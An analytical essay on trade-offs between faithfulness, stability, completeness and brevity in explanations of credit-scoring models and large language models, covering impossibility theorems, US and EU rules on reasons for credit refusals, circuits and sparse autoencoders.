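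Reporting a tie among five interchangeable inputs also discards the order in which the model ranks them. There are 120 possible orders, so the tie loses log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits, of information. Retraining would probably produce a different order, but the discarded one is still true of the model the bank uses. For debugging a model in use, Caraker and colleagues therefore recommend that model's own attributions, with a warning that they are unstable.

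The bank could also give up faithfulness and always list income first. That ranking would be stable and complete, but it would contradict half the models if the inputs were interchangeable. Caraker and colleagues argue that reporting a tie is better than guessing in this way. They conclude that only two families of methods are worth considering, those that explain a single model and those that average over many.

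Their proof of this leaves out methods that report probabilities or confidence intervals. One such method, which they tested, does not rank two inputs if their confidence intervals overlap. At a correlation of 0.7, its rankings flipped 0.8% of the time, compared with 3.1% for DASH and 16.4% for a single model. But it ranked only about 22 of the 40 pairs, while the other two ranked all 40.

### The survey of 77 datasets

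To find out how common unstable rankings are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted models with different seeds on each of 77 public benchmark datasets. They then looked at every pair of inputs with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for any of those pairs, the less common order appeared in more than 10% of the models (at least 3 of the 20). By this test, 52 datasets were unstable, or 68%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 77%.

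This figure is the share of datasets with at least one unstable pair of features, even if that pair is near the bottom of the ranking. They introduce it as the share in which the most important feature changes, which the survey didn't measure. Datasets with more features have more pairs that could be unstable, which may partly explain why the rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

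Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models are too few to catch every unstable pair. If the less common order has a true share of 10%, it appears in 3 or more of 20 models only 32% of the time. With a true share of 15%, it does so about 60% of the time. But chance can also make a stable pair look unstable. An order with a true share of 5% appears in 3 or more of 20 models about 7.5% of the time. A dataset with ten such pairs, varying independently, would have a 54% chance of counting as unstable even though all ten pairs are stable. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 68%.

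The choice of datasets and settings matters too. Benchmark datasets may contain more overlapping inputs than a lender would keep in its model. In a check on eight datasets, four to six were unstable, depending on the number and depth of the trees and the learning rate.

### What the proofs assume

Caraker and colleagues checked their mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The theorem is therefore correct, but Lean can't check whether its assumptions describe real models. (It did catch two contradictions in their first set of assumptions.) Their results need assumptions of very different strength:

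| Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| No ranking is faithful, stable and complete | Two models rank a pair of inputs in opposite orders |
| Each order appears half the time | The two inputs are interchangeable, and training treats them alike |
| The favoured input gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of the other, where ρ is their correlation | A formula for how often the trees use each input, and attributions in proportion to that use |
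| Averaged attributions tie exactly | Each input is the favoured one equally often, and each use of an input earns the same credit in every model |

The third result fits real models poorly. For a correlation of 0.9, its formula gives a ratio of 5.26, but in experiments the favoured input was used only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as the others, depending on tree depth. The first result doesn't depend on that formula, and anyone can check its assumption by training a few models.

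### Why a refused applicant and a researcher need different rankings

A refused applicant wants to know why this model refused her. The theorem doesn't prevent the bank from telling her, because a single model can have a ranking that is both faithful and complete. The rankings from another 25 models would be of little use to her. Caraker and colleagues suggest a letter that names income and the debt ratio as joint main factors. That letter would stay the same after retraining, but it would explain her refusal less accurately if the model in use relied mostly on the debt ratio.

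A researcher who wants to know what drives default needs a ranking that holds across training runs. If income ranks first with one random seed and the debt ratio with another, their order in any one model is due to chance in training. It is then better to call them tied, even though they may not be tied in any individual model.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reach a similar conclusion about a choice within SHAP in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. As SHAP fills in an applicant's details, it needs values for the ones still missing. The interventional version draws these values from other people, regardless of the details already filled in, while the observational version uses those details to estimate the missing ones.

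For example, suppose a model's score is 2 × income and ignores the debt ratio. Both inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is −0.8. An applicant has an income of −1 and a debt ratio of 1, so her score is −2. The interventional version gives income −2 and the ratio 0. In the observational version, her debt ratio alone suggests an income of −0.8 and so a score of −1.6. Averaging over the two orders of adding the inputs gives income −1.2 and the ratio −0.8.

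The second answer would mislead her, because the model would give her the same score whatever her debt ratio was. Chen and colleagues tested this on Lending Club data. They ranked each applicant's inputs by each version, then replaced up to ten of them with average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking.

This result was almost certain in advance, because for a model like theirs the interventional score equals the change from setting an input to its average. The test also changes one input at a time, but when a real applicant's income rises, her debt ratio falls too. Still, the test shows how an explanation can credit inputs that have no effect on the decision.

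For scientific discovery, Chen and colleagues found the opposite. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes, and fitted a Lasso, a model that tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational version found more of the 40 genes at every point in the ranking because it gave some credit to genes that the Lasso had dropped. A model that spreads weight over correlated genes had a similar benefit, so the researcher can change the model instead of the explanation.

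*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that this problem affects many ways of measuring importance when inputs overlap, not just Shapley values, the idea from game theory behind SHAP. Spreading the credit doesn't guarantee stability either. Caraker and colleagues prove that their theorem still applies to the observational version if the two inputs have equal effects and play the same causal role. Their experiments add little to this because, as they acknowledge, the software they used doesn't implement that version exactly.

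Auditors may need either kind of explanation. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a lender's model uses postcode as a stand-in for race, and postcode is correlated with income. If the two are about equally important, an audit of a single model will rank postcode above income about half the time. That ranking is fine for a question about the model in use, but unreliable for a question about how the lender builds models.

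The observational version can also reveal indirect dependence. Chen and colleagues trained a model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. The observational version gave some of the credit to body mass index, which the model didn't use, because it is correlated with the model's inputs. An auditor could use the same method to look for indirect dependence on a protected characteristic that the lender had left out.

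### Other conflicts that researchers have proved

Stability can also mean that one explanation holds from case to case within the same model. *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that explain an output by removing inputs and observing how the output changes. Suppose a program recommends 4 units of insulin for a diabetic patient with three positive test results, and attributes 1 unit to the first, 1 to the second and 2 to the third. A doctor would expect it to recommend 2 units without the third result, but it might recommend 3 and attribute 1.5 to each of the other two.

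An explanation provably cannot always be interpretable, consistent and efficient at once. It is interpretable if it belongs to some set of functions that people can read, consistent if the same function explains every case, and efficient if its output equals the model's output for the case in question. The three conflict because a single function that matches the model in every case is the model itself, which by assumption is too complicated to read. SHAP is not consistent, the full model is not interpretable, and a short formula for all cases is not efficient.

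In the last case the formula can still be what they call truthful, meaning that it matches the readable part of the model exactly. Let a and b be 1 when an input is present and −1 when it is absent, and let the model be 1 + 2a + 3b + ab. If people can read sums but not products, the truthful explanation is 1 + 2a + 3b. With both inputs present, it gives 6 where the model gives 7. It gives each input's average effect correctly but leaves out how the inputs interact. Allowing a few different formulas for different cases can reduce the error, but it makes the explanation somewhat less consistent.

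A different conflict arises when a model's output jumps. Suppose a lender approves everyone with an income of at least $30,000 and refuses everyone else, so that one cent can change the output from 0 to 1. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, call an explanation E locally faithful to a model f if, for some constant c > 0 and all cases x′ close to x,

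distance between E(x) and E(x′) ≥ c × |f(x) − f(x′)|

With c = 0.5, the explanations on either side of the $30,000 line must differ by at least 0.5, however close the incomes are. Stability requires the difference to shrink to zero as the incomes get closer, so no explanation can have both properties at the jump. Sengupta and colleagues stress that this doesn't make reliable explanations impossible in general. A lender can use a smoother model, or measure stability only away from the jumps.

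Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, study explanations of what would have changed a decision, such as "If Alice's annual income had been $35,000, she would have been eligible." They list nine properties and find seven sets of them that no method can always satisfy. All other combinations are possible, except those that include one property but exclude another that it implies.

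One of the seven sets requires that everybody get an explanation, that the explanation mention only values the person doesn't already have, and that everyone with those values get a different decision. Suppose a model predicts recovery only for patients who take exactly one of two drugs. A patient who takes neither asks what would change the prediction. Taking the first drug doesn't guarantee a change, because the model doesn't predict recovery for patients who take both. The same is true of the second drug, and taking both leaves the prediction unchanged, so no explanation for this patient meets the requirements.

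The conflict disappears if the advice only has to work for a patient who changes nothing else, since the first drug is then a correct answer. Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing methods meet only this weaker requirement. These methods can always produce an answer, but they have less coverage because the advice holds for one person and not for everyone with the same values.

Proving that the three properties can't all hold doesn't show which one to give up. The proof that DASH is the best method of its kind doesn't settle this either, because it covers only methods that report ties, and a bank choosing among those has already decided to give up completeness. Someone who always puts fidelity first can accept every theorem here, explain the model in use and put up with a ranking that changes next year. The researcher studying default has reason to object to that policy, because a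 faithful account of one model may not answer their question.

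## What the law asks of the reasons for a credit refusal

A lender writing to a refused applicant can't freely choose between a faithful ranking and a stable one, because American and European law both require the explanation to be faithful to the decision. The two differ on how much else the lender should tell the applicant.

### Principal reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars American lenders from discriminating and entitles refused applicants to reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant the outcome. A refusal letter must either give specific reasons, including the principal ones, or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days. Citing the lender's internal policies or saying that she failed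 to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The bank's sentence about having considered all the information would not be enough either.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This makes fidelity a minimum requirement and settles one of the choices within SHAP. The observational version can assign influence to a fact that the model never used, but a lender can't give such a fact as a reason, because the reasons may relate only to factors that its system scored.

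Fidelity also takes priority over agreement with what people already know. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan.

The law protects parsimony less strongly. The commentary doesn't set a number of reasons, but it says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. Since the remark about four is only advice, a lender with six principal reasons would have to list all six. But the commentary doesn't say how much a factor must matter to be "principal", so a lender has some room to keep the list short.

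The law doesn't require lenders to describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so a letter may say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The shorter wording is accurate, but it may not tell the applicant what to change.

The commentary also accepts more than one way of selecting the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants, and report the largest shortfalls. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and the points are as follows:

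| Factor | This applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 10 | 22 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 8 | 17 | 26 |
| Years in job | 20 | 22 | 24 |

Debts have the largest shortfall by the first method (12 points, against 9 for credit history), but credit history has the largest by the second (18 points, against 15 for debts). This difference doesn't show in a letter that lists both factors, but on a longer scorecard the two methods can produce different lists of four factors. So the law doesn't require stability, even between two methods of explaining the same score.

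For a scorecard that adds up points, the second method gives the same numbers as the interventional version of SHAP, apart from the sign. The second method is harder to apply to a model whose inputs interact, because no factor has points of its own. The commentary allows any other method with "substantially similar" results, but it's unclear what that means when neither original method can be used.

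A lender's reasons must also be faithful to the whole decision, which may involve more than a model, so even a perfect explanation of the model could give the wrong reasons for a refusal. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the model scored the same facts. If her score is borderline and the officer refuses her after a review, the reasons must come from both the score and the review.

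### What happened to the guidance on complex algorithms

The CFPB published two circulars applying these rules to newer models. In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB said a lender can't excuse vague or inaccurate reasons by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. Circular 2023-03 dealt with sample letters such as the CFPB's form C-1, which has a checklist of short reasons like "Credit application incomplete". The CFPB (2023) repeated that the reasons must accurately describe the factors used, so a lender can't tick the nearest item if it doesn't fit.

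Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. They were among 67 documents the bureau withdrew that day during a review, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawals are not necessarily final. A trade column, Liput's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026), reports a new Circular 2026-03 with much the same message as Circular 2022-03. The new number may be a mistake for 2022-03, so it would be unwise to rely on the report.

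Regulation B, which the circulars interpreted, still requires specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB amended it in 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the statement of reasons. Lenders therefore have the same duty as before, although they no longer have the circulars' explicit warning about complex models.

*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan, and to give them a way to correct mistakes. A list of four reasons doesn't help customers much in finding mistakes, because the wrong entry may be in a record that the letter doesn't mention. A customer checking her file will accept a long list because it is complete, even if the same list would be useless for explaining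 why the bank refused her.

### Why a formula is not enough in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, entitles people to receive, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision that significantly affects them is based solely on automated processing (Article 15(1)(h)).

The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria automatically assessed the customer's creditworthiness. The customer asked how the firm had reached its assessment, and the firm said trade secrecy protected the answer.

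The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data. As in the United States, fidelity is a minimum requirement. But the explanation must also be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. A firm does not meet these conditions by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail.

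The bank's full list of 400 conditions would therefore almost certainly fail, despite its perfect fidelity. European law also sets a minimum standard of clarity and brevity, which an explanation must meet however faithful it is.

The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A lender might write, "With €300 less in monthly debt payments, you would have qualified." Amgoud and Cooper study this kind of explanation, which need only be true of the person who receives it. The American letter can be shorter. It can give "Length of residence" as a reason without explaining how the lender used that factor, which probably wouldn't satisfy the Court.

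A firm that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the customer's. The Court added that national law can't settle this in advance by excluding access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The Court thus rejected a fixed order of priorities, though between disclosure and secrecy rather than between two desirable qualities of an explanation. The same case can also have two explanations, since the judge may receive the formula and the customer a short account.

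### Decisions that involve a person

Article 15(1)(h) helps less when a loan officer makes the final decision. Many of these cases are covered by a newer law, the EU's AI Act, which classes checking a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use of AI. Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that a high-risk AI system played in a decision about them, and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way, the person considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

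Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026, the Act's general starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal would not change the date for Article 86, which is in another chapter, but it would postpone the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. People could therefore have a right whose scope is unclear, and a bank could have to explain a system before the system's supplier has to document it.

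The three rules treat the desiderata like this:

| Rule | Threshold | What can give way | Not asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B, § 1002.9 | Fidelity to the factors used, with every principal reason included | Detail about how a factor counted; brevity, if there are many principal reasons | Stability; coverage of other applicants |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Fidelity to the procedure used; clarity and brevity | Technical detail | Stability; coverage of other applicants |
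| AI Act, Article 86 | A clear and meaningful account of the system's role | Everything beyond the decision's main elements | Stability; coverage of other applicants |

These rules require lenders to be able to explain any decision within their scope, which is coverage in Dembinsky and colleagues' sense. None of them requires an explanation to hold for any other applicant, so two sisters with nearly identical files could lawfully receive different reasons, as long as each letter is true of the decision it explains.

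Caraker and colleagues suggested a letter that names income and the debt ratio as joint main factors. Under the rules, an American lender could send this letter only if both were principal reasons in the model it used to refuse the applicant.

### A proposal to choose desiderata by reader

The AI Act doesn't tell banks which explanation method to use, and researchers disagree about whether it legally requires XAI methods at all. Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, in *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, a paper from 2025, offer a way to choose. They reduce an earlier list of 17 properties to six desiderata:

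- faithfulness to the model
- robustness, which is roughly stability
- intuitiveness, meaning that lay people can understand the explanation
- verifiability, meaning that experts can compare it with what they know
- actionability, meaning that it suggests what to change
- scalability, meaning that computers can produce it in a reasonable time, even for large models

They call faithfulness essential in every use, since an unfaithful explanation is "useless at best, and possibly harmful". The other priorities depend on what the AI system does and who wants the explanation. Lending counts as access to a resource, so explanations of lending decisions should be verifiable and actionable. A refused applicant who wants to change the outcome needs an intuitive and actionable explanation, while an auditor checking compliance needs a verifiable one from a method that scales.

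This supports the claim that different uses need different priorities, but only by argument, because Krutský and colleagues didn't test their scheme on applicants or auditors. They also don't settle how to combine the desiderata. At one point they advise choosing the method that meets the largest number of the selected desiderata. Taken literally, this could mean choosing an unfaithful method because it met enough of the others. In their worked example, they more sensibly look for the most robust of the faithful methods.

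They leave coverage off their list because they treat the choice between explaining one case and explaining the whole model as a separate question. That choice makes little difference to an applicant but may be the most important one for an auditor.

### What a supervisor needs to see

Suppose the bank's 400 conditions include a rule that refuses everyone from a certain postcode, but changes the outcome for only 6 of the 1,000 applicants. The 12-condition tree could leave this rule out and lose only 0.6 percentage points of fidelity. Accurate letters would mention the postcode only to those six people, and none of them would learn whether the bank had approved similar applicants from elsewhere. A supervisor looking for unlawful rules has to see how the model treats all applicants, including those it approves.

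American supervisors have guidance on examining whole models, but it is much weaker than the rule on letters. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* in April 2026. It replaced the earlier guidance and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. One of the agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, says the guidance sets no enforceable standards and promises not to criticise banks for departing from it.

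In November 2026 the OCC added a framework for examining banks' use of AI, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the agency's term for AI. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists explainability as one of nine factors a bank could consider when assessing a system's risk. The framework, which also isn't binding, suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Such rare harms are a good reason to want coverage, because a high average score can hide a rule that affects six people.

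Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the framework does not deal with models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group also wants independent audits of lending models. The first complaint is weaker than it sounds, because Regulation B already requires a reason and, as Morrison Foerster note, the framework leaves banks' legal duties unchanged. The case for audits is stronger, because an applicant can see whether her letter is short and clear, but only someone with access to the model can check whether the letter meets the threshold for fidelity.

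The amendments to Regulation B that took effect on July 21, 2026 removed what Cooley calls the "effects test". Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender didn't intend it. Such a pattern can't be detected from a single letter, so federal supervisors now have one less reason to compare letters.

### Whether legal priorities say anything about good explanations

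One might object that these rules concern what lenders must disclose, which is different from what explains a refusal well. Legislators also care about costs, trade secrets and whether a court can enforce a rule. "Length of residence" may be enough for an American letter and too little for a European one, but it explains the same refusal equally well in both. If the CFPB deleted its remark about four reasons, a fifth reason would be no more helpful than it is now.

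Legal rules can't prove which order of priorities is correct, as the objection says, but some of these rules rest on claims about explanations that could be true or false. The CFPB's remark is a claim about what helps applicants, though the commentary cites no evidence for it. The Court of Justice reasoned that people need to understand an automated decision in order to contest it. If applicants contested decisions just as well with the full formula, that would be evidence against the Court's view of what they need.

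The Court could reject the formula and still put fidelity first, because a customer who can't read a formula loses nothing they could have used. Its rejection of the detailed description of every step is harder to square with that priority, since some customers could follow the description if they had the time. For them, the shorter account gives up some fidelity to be quicker to read.

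## Explaining a language model: short accounts and faithful ones

A customer with enough time could follow every step in calculating a credit score, but nobody could do that for a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. The model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, and its predictions depend on billions of parameters, also called weights.

A printout of the weights and the code that uses them would be a perfectly faithful explanation, like the bank's list of 400 conditions. Suzuki and Wang estimate in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) that a person reading day and night takes in about 4 billion bits of text a year. A model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, holds 56 billion bits even with each parameter rounded to 8 bits. Reading it would take about 14 years, and the reader would probably still understand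 very little.

### A theorem about complete explanations

Suzuki and Wang prove a limit on how much an explanation can be shortened and still be complete. They show that four conditions can't all hold: the model works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful.

Let X be a prompt and Y the correct reply, both drawn from the environment, and let Q(Y | X) be the probability that the model gives to that reply. With E for an average over prompts and replies, the theorem states that

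E[−log Q(Y | X)] + E[L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y | X)] + c

- The first term is the expected log perplexity, which measures performance. The perplexity of a reply is 1/Q, so if the model gives the correct reply a probability of 1/8, the log perplexity is 3 bits. Lower is better.
- e is an explanation of what the model does with prompt X, |e| is its length in characters, and L is the largest number of bits that a character takes (7 for plain English text). The explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can calculate from it the probability of every possible reply, to any accuracy.
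- C(Y | X) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the reply when given the prompt. Its average measures how complex the environment is.
- c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the prompt or the reply.

In words, the log perplexity plus the length of the explanation must be at least the complexity of the environment, apart from small terms.

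The proof uses the same kind of two-part message as minimum description length. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the probability of every reply, so encoding the correct reply takes about −log Q bits. The explanation, the code for the reply and a fixed decoder together make a program that prints the reply. By definition, no such program can be shorter than C(Y | X). The extra logarithm comes from marking where the explanation ends.

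Three invented tasks show when the theorem requires a long explanation:

| Correct reply | Complexity (bits) | Log perplexity of a good model | Minimum length of a complete explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 zeros | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1,000 new coin tosses | About 1,000 | 1,000 | Almost 0 |
| 1,000 coin tosses recorded in an old book | About 1,000 | Almost 0 | About 1,000 |

New coin tosses are complex, but no model can predict them, so "every sequence is equally likely" is a complete explanation of the best model. A model that has memorised past tosses predicts those perfectly, so a complete explanation of it has to contain them. Explanations must be long when the correct replies are predictable but follow no simple pattern, as with many facts about the world.

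### Whether complete faithfulness should go

Suzuki and Wang conclude that complete faithfulness is usually the condition to give up. Users of a chatbot can't simplify the world it has to talk about, they won't accept bad performance, and an explanation too long to read doesn't help them. Suzuki and Wang therefore advise researchers to explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for an application, and regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete.

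The inequality is weaker than this advice suggests. A program can always print a reply by storing its text, so C(Y | X) is never much more than the length of the reply, or about 20,000 bits for a 500-word reply. So the theorem can't require an explanation of the model's behaviour on that prompt to be much longer than the reply, which is short enough for anyone to read.

The same argument gives a stronger result if one explanation must cover many prompts. Suppose a model has memorised a million random six-digit phone numbers. Each number takes about 20 bits, so a complete explanation of the model needs at least 20 million bits, or nearly 3 million characters.

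This example also shows a problem with using shortness as a stand-in for interpretability. Suzuki and Wang treat shortness as necessary for interpretability, though not sufficient. To the objection that a long text can be easy to understand if it is repetitive, they reply that such a text has a short equivalent. But a phone book isn't repetitive and has no short equivalent, and people understand it without reading it all. "The model looks up the name in this list", followed by the list, could be a complete and understandable explanation millions of characters long. Real language models don't keep their facts in such a tidy list, so the phone book objection may not help much in practice, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

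The theorem also covers only complete faithfulness. It sets no minimum length for an explanation that is 99% faithful, so someone who wants a high minimum for fidelity can accept the theorem. Nor can anyone calculate the complexity of a real environment. Suzuki and Wang only hypothesize that no short program could do a language model's job, based on the failure of earlier, smaller programs to write good text. For lending, the small scoring model that matched neural networks on the FICO records suggests that a complete and readable explanation is sometimes available with little loss of accuracy.

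Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, deals with partial faithfulness. He first shows that if an explanation's shortest program is shorter than the model's, the explanation must differ from the model somewhere. If the two agreed everywhere, the explanation's program would also compute the model, so the model's shortest program could be no longer than the explanation's.

How much error this causes depends on the model. For functions whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate, Rao finds that the complexity of an explanation grows only moderately as the permitted error shrinks, but exponentially with the number of inputs. If each input can take ten values, a table listing the output for every combination needs 100 entries for two inputs and 10 billion for ten. A language model can have far more inputs than that, since a prompt can contain thousands of words. Many functions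 have patterns that make such a table unnecessary, and the field of mechanistic interpretability tries to find those patterns in language models.

### Circuits: faithful, complete and minimal

A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, found in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which are components that move information from one word's position to another. Together these heads find the names, discount any name that occurs twice and output the one that remains.

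To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences. They then measured F, the average difference between the model's scores for the correct name and the other name. For the whole model M, F was 3.56. They judged the circuit C on three criteria:

- **Faithfulness** requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.
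- **Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to stay alike after losing the same heads. For every set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small.
- **Minimality** requires the circuit to need every head. For each head, there should be some set K such that removing the head as well as K noticeably changes F. All 26 passed, though the change was only about 1% of 3.56 for some.

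Completeness matters because networks have redundant parts. When Wang and colleagues removed the three heads that normally copy the correct name, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. Removing random sets of heads, or whole groups with the same function, then produced only small differences between the circuit and the model. But the circuit failed the hardest test, which searched for the set of heads whose removal would make the two differ most and reached a difference of 3.09.

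A smaller circuit, which left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the correct name's score, came within 0.1 of the model's normal performance. It was closer than the full circuit but less complete. Ranking fidelity first doesn't settle which circuit is better, because faithfulness and completeness are both kinds of fidelity.

Later work shows that a circuit's length depends strongly on the fidelity required. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) finds that three heads in GPT-2 small are enough for a fidelity threshold of 0.9 on this task, while 0.95 takes four. In five models trained with different random seeds, two heads are enough for 0.9. These numbers are far below 26, partly because backup heads add nothing while the main heads are working.

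Researchers also count edges, the connections between components. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that, when an automatic method chose the edges, a standard model needed 4,000 to reach 90% faithfulness on the task and 16,000 to reach 95%. A model trained to resist misleading inputs needed 1,000 for 90% and 2,000 for 95%. At 85%, the two models needed the same number, so the threshold also determines whether one model seems easier to explain than the other.

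A complete circuit can require more neurons than a faithful one. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a median of 12 neurons was enough for 95% faithfulness on prompts in the style of children's stories. With 20 neurons, 14 of the 16 circuits were that faithful. But removing the circuit from the model cut the probability of the predicted word to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. In some of the others, the model could reach the same word by another route that the circuit left out.

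Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied larger models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Their prompts contained up to a dozen sentences labelled with arbitrary words, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, followed by a new sentence to label. In a model with 1,152 heads, a circuit of 79 kept about 60% of the correct label's lead over the wrong one. A circuit of 189 heads did better than the whole model, because many of the heads it left out suppress the correct answer. Gao and Gao count this circuit as complete within the layers that carry out the task. But an explanation that outperforms the model misrepresents it. When the labels were symbols, the larger circuit overshot the model's performance by more than the smaller one fell short of it.

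Their circuit isn't minimal either, since removing any single head makes little difference. No head directly adds more than 0.2 to the lead, so a lead of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. In practice many more contribute, and the model has no short list of crucial heads.

Another option is to train a model that is easier to explain. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models in which most weights are zero. Their circuits are about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predict text about equally well. Forcing more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable, so developers can give up performance instead of fidelity. Larger sparse models can be more capable and also have simpler circuits. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that sparse models are difficult to keep interpretable beyond tens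 of millions of nonzero weights, and that training them takes much more computing power than training ordinary models.

### Sparse autoencoders: accurate or sparse

A circuit made of heads doesn't show what information the heads pass on. At each word, a language model's internal state is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for something people recognise, such as French text or a legal topic.

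The number of active features, called L₀, measures parsimony. Fidelity is how well the sum reconstructs the original list. One measure of fidelity is the share of the variation that the sum explains. Another, which *SAEBench* (2025) calls loss recovered, is how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original list. If the model's error is normally 3, rises to 10 without the list and is 3.7 with the reconstruction, the SAE has recovered 90% of the loss.

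One design in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explained 76% of the variation with about 32 active features. In *ClasSAE* (2026), which used different data, designs with roughly 350 to 380 active features explained between 90% and 98.6%. Another design there used 1,184, about three times as many, and explained 99.1%, half a percentage point more than the best of the smaller ones.

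Better designs can sometimes avoid the trade-off. *Aligned Training* (2026) introduces a training method that improved reconstruction at every sparsity level tested in two language models. A researcher who switches to it gains fidelity without using more features.

A good score on both measures doesn't guarantee the right features, though. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. When the SAEs could use fewer features than the data contained, those with wrong features reconstructed the data better than one with the true features. For example, if two features nearly always occur together and the SAE may use only one, a blend of the two reconstructs their sum almost perfectly, while either true feature alone misses half of it.

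Too many active features can also be a problem. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports another artificial test, in which one type of SAE found 77% of the true features when about 4 were active at a time, but only 15% when about 15 were active. An SAE can therefore reproduce a model's internal state accurately while misidentifying the features that make up that state. *SAEBench* calls the curve of sparsity against fidelity necessary but not sufficient for judging SAEs.

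### Explanatory virtues for neural networks

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) try to add what these scores leave out. They draw on Kuhn, on Wojtowicz and DeDeo's Bayesian account, and on two other philosophical traditions. One motivation is a case in which two teams studied the same model on the same task and proposed contradictory mechanisms, though both explanations seemed valid.

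Their framework first requires an explanation to refer to real parts of the network, describe a chain of causes and make predictions that could prove false. Among explanations that meet these requirements, they consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues. They don't rank these three, and they accept that simplicity may sometimes have to take priority over accuracy.

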